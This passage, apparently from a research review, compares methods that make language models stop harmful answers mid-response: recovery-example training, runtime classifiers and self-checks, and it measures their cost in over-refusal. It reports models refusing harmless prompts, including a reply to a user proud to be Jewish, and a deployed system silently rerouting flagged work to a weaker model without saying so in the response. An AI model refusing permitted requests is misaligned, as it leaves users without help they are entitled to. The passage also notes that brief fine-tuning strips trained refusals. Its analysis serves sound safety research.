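| Circuit breakers | Original model | No | MT-Bench −0.07 (Mistral), −0.05 (Llama) | WildChat +1.4 (Mistral), +4.0 (Llama) |

In the first three rows, every change in helpfulness could be due to chance. Qi and colleagues measured the clearest loss on a test of whole answers, 2.3 points in Llama 2. By comparison, standard refusal training alone lowered the average MT-Bench grade of Xie and colleagues' models by 0.76. A developer worried about the quality of everyday answers would probably improve them more by using better harmless data than by leaving out the refusals that come partway through a response.

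The over-refusal results in the last column are less reassuring. Half of the rows have no over-refusal test, and the one large increase, in DeRTa, came from a model whose AlpacaEval score had hardly changed. A good helpfulness score therefore can't replace the missing tests.

### Conflicting results for Gemma and Llama 2

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested over-refusal in two models trained on recovery examples, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B. Gemma's refusals hardly changed on ordinary benchmarks, and it refused three fewer prompts on XSTest. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had no reason to make this training look good.

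Yet Zhang and colleagues describe the trained models as "often rejecting benign queries at double-digit rates" and say that the training substantially increases over-refusal. Gemma's only double-digit rate is 12.8% on XSTest, which is lower than the original model's. The claim must therefore depend mostly on Llama 2, for which they say that the gain in robustness came with more over-refusal. They plot the Llama 2 rates as curves without printing the values, so they give no exact figures to support the claim.

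The Gemma figures are much more likely to be total refusal rates than increases over the original model, although Zhang and colleagues write that they measured the increase for this training. If 12.8% were an increase, the trained Gemma would refuse 26.8% of XSTest, and the text would be right. But the same row has 1.5% for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 2.0% for GPQA, and the original model refuses 1.5% of each. If these were increases, refusals would have roughly doubled or more wherever the original model ever refused, and stayed at zero everywhere else.

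Depth may be a better explanation. An appendix plots refusals of harmless prompts against prefill length, up to 600 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on recovery examples have more false positives in this test and become less stable as the prefill gets longer, especially on XSTest. A model could refuse no more often than before at the start of a response, as Gemma does, and still be more likely to refuse further in, which would be a spurious abort.

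The appendix doesn't describe the text used in these prefills. If it was the opening of a harmless answer, this is the closest published measurement of spurious aborts, and the result is unfavourable to recovery examples. However, most XSTest questions need only a short reply, so a prefill of several hundred tokens may go past the natural end of the answer, where a model could behave oddly for reasons unrelated to safety.

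The training also reduced average attack success more in Llama 2 (from 47.0% to 12.0%) than in Gemma (from 76.5% to 62.5%) across four kinds of attack on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Gemma may have kept its helpfulness partly because the training changed it less. Without the Llama 2 values, we can't tell how much of the conflict comes from depth and how much from the choice of model. Gemma's unchanged refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about recovery examples in general.

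### Stopping harmful text without retraining

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers as it writes them. Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, the software pauses the answer at intervals, makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds to the copy the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues.

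In the second method, the linear classifier described earlier uses the model's internal state at the marker to determine whether to stop, and the model writes nothing after the marker. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 600,000 such states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers.

They compared both methods with external classifiers and with self-checking, which asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column is an average over four sets of harmful requests, each with a 500-token harmful prefill. The last column is calculated as explained below.

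| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped (%) | MMLU, as reported (%) | XSTest, as reported (%) | XSTest, total a user could meet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Recovery examples | 55.6 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Re-inserted marker | 87.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 14.0–20.2 |
| Linear classifier | 99.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 14.0–14.4 |
| Self-checking | 97.0 | 3.4 | 20.6 | 14.0–34.6 |
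| Llama Guard 4 | 93.4 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 14.0–15.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 98.0 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 14.0–22.6 |

The linear classifier's reported XSTest rate is thirty times lower than that of recovery examples, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the first two rows count the model's own refusals and the others count only flags from periodic checks. A user could encounter both, and the total would depend on how much they overlap. It would stay at 14.0% if every flag fell on a prompt that Gemma had already refused, and would rise to the sum of the two rates if every flag fell on an answer that Gemma would otherwise have finished.

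By this measure, recovery examples and the linear classifier differ by only a few prompts, which chance could explain. The ranges are approximate. Several of the reported rates don't work out to a whole number of prompts out of 250, so they may be averages over several depths. If so, the share of answers with at least one flag could be higher. The count for recovery examples could also be too low if the refusal detector missed late refusals.

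The linear classifier stops far more harmful text, and it doesn't affect the quality of the answers it lets through because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The novelist would get either the scene that the original Gemma would have written or one that the classifier cut off. An operator who found that the classifier cut off too many scenes could raise its threshold without retraining the model.

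Each check by the linear classifier takes about 25 milliseconds, so checking her 1,100-token scene every 25 tokens would add about a second. Re-inserting the marker is slower because each check adds up to 20 tokens. The model would write up to 80% more text if the software checked every 25 tokens, or up to 20% more if it checked every 100.

All of these checks need an operator who controls the software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, whereas the effects of training are built into the parameters. Later fine-tuning may weaken those effects, however. Fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. A publisher might therefore accept some loss of helpfulness for protection that a customer unintentionally removes by fine-tuning the model.

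### False alarms in deployed classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations with its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a later system that flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial, in which it didn't block anything.

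Most of the drop from 0.38% seems to come from changes other than the new design, such as the choice of threshold, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%, but human testers found weaknesses in them more often.

These low rates don't show that a classifier would let dark but harmless answers through. The flags cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an answer about a poisoned glass of wine probably wouldn't trigger one. The rates are also percentages of all traffic. If 1% of queries concerned related science and all the flags were on those queries, the classifier would block 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear classifier flagged harmless science requests more often than the external classifiers did.

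Their training method directly addresses the risk of a false alarm somewhere in a long answer. The classifier gives each position t a score for harm, zₜ, averaged over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger it. The loss at each position then has the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions and τ is 1. In a harmless answer, the most suspicious passage dominates the loss. A position with a score of 2 has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. In a harmful answer, an innocent opening has almost no weight, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to call it harmful. DeRTa, by contrast, trains the model to say "sorry" after every opening, including innocent ones.

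A second check also prevents many false alarms. The linear classifier passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system flags only 0.05% after combining their scores. If the first classifier stopped everything it passes on, it would interrupt about 110 times as many conversations. A model trained to refuse mid-response has no second check, because the refusal becomes part of the answer as soon as the model writes it.

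Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much the rate can vary by subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. An August 2026 update reduced this rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, although the system still blocks toxicology and other subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also reports that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

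Some switches happen in the middle of a task. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed the work to an older model. This reduces helpfulness less than a spurious abort does, because the user can still get a finished answer. But the user may not notice the switch, because the system recorded it in a separate log and not in the response.

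### How much models already over-refuse

A mid-response refusal may matter less to users of a model that already refuses many harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often open-weight models refuse such requests, and the newest models they tested date from late 2024 and early 2025. The table gives some of their results. OR-Bench is the full set of alarming prompts, and BOLD is a set of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. The XSTest rates are recalculated for the 250 safe prompts, on the assumption that the published rates used all 450.

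| Model | Refusals: OR-Bench (%) | Refusals: BOLD (%) | Refusals: XSTest, recalculated (%) | Harmful answers: OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 8.9 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

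The median refusal rate on OR-Bench across the audit is about 3%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that each family of models behaves much the same from one generation to the next. The Llama results on OR-Bench fit that conclusion poorly, because the refusal rate fell by two-thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely refused harmless prompts and rarely answered harmful ones, so standard training doesn't have to cause a high rate of over-refusal, at least against plain requests.

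Averages can hide larger losses on particular subjects here too. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Most experiments on mid-response refusals used models from the stricter half of this table, where additional refusals are harder to notice. A more permissive model, such as Llama-3.3-70B, would be a better subject. If its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 0.3% to 2%, the increase would be unmistakable with 80,000 prompts, and users would notice it more than they would in a stricter model.

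Two tests of the same model can also differ by more than the effect of the training. For the original Gemma-2-9B, the recalculated XSTest rate corresponds to 22 refusals, while Zhang and colleagues' rate corresponds to 35. This gap of 13 prompts is over four times the difference they found between the original and the trained Gemma. Comparing a "before" figure from one paper with an "after" figure from another is therefore an unreliable way to measure the effect of training.

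The audit's check on its judge models also contains an error. One researcher reviewed 50 responses on which the two judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. If the judges gave different labels, those counts can't total more than 50.

### What the small differences can rule out

The matched comparisons are good evidence that recovery examples don't have to make everyday answers much worse. If training the model to refuse later had caused a general decline similar to the 0.76 grade points lost with standard training, Xie and colleagues would have seen it.

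The same comparisons reveal almost nothing about spurious aborts in long, dark answers. Suppose the training made a model break off 10% of those answers, including one in ten of the novelist's scenes, and changed nothing else. If ten of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions called for such an answer, the model would break off one of them on average. That would lower its win rate by about 0.06 points, far less than random variation.

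Only tests that give the model a reason to refuse can provide evidence about aborts, and their results are mixed. Gemma's XSTest rate didn't rise, and recovery examples reduced over-refusal in two of Xie and colleagues' four models. But DeRTa more than tripled over-refusal, and Zhang and colleagues found more false positives at greater depths, as expected from the argument about refusal triggers. Some loss in long answers on dark subjects therefore seems more likely than none, but no published figure shows whether it affects one answer in ten or one in a thousand.

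An operator who hosts the model can avoid this uncertainty by using a classifier and adjusting it on real traffic. A publisher of open-weight models can't rely on customers to run a classifier, so it has the most reason to measure spurious aborts before training a model to refuse partway through a response.
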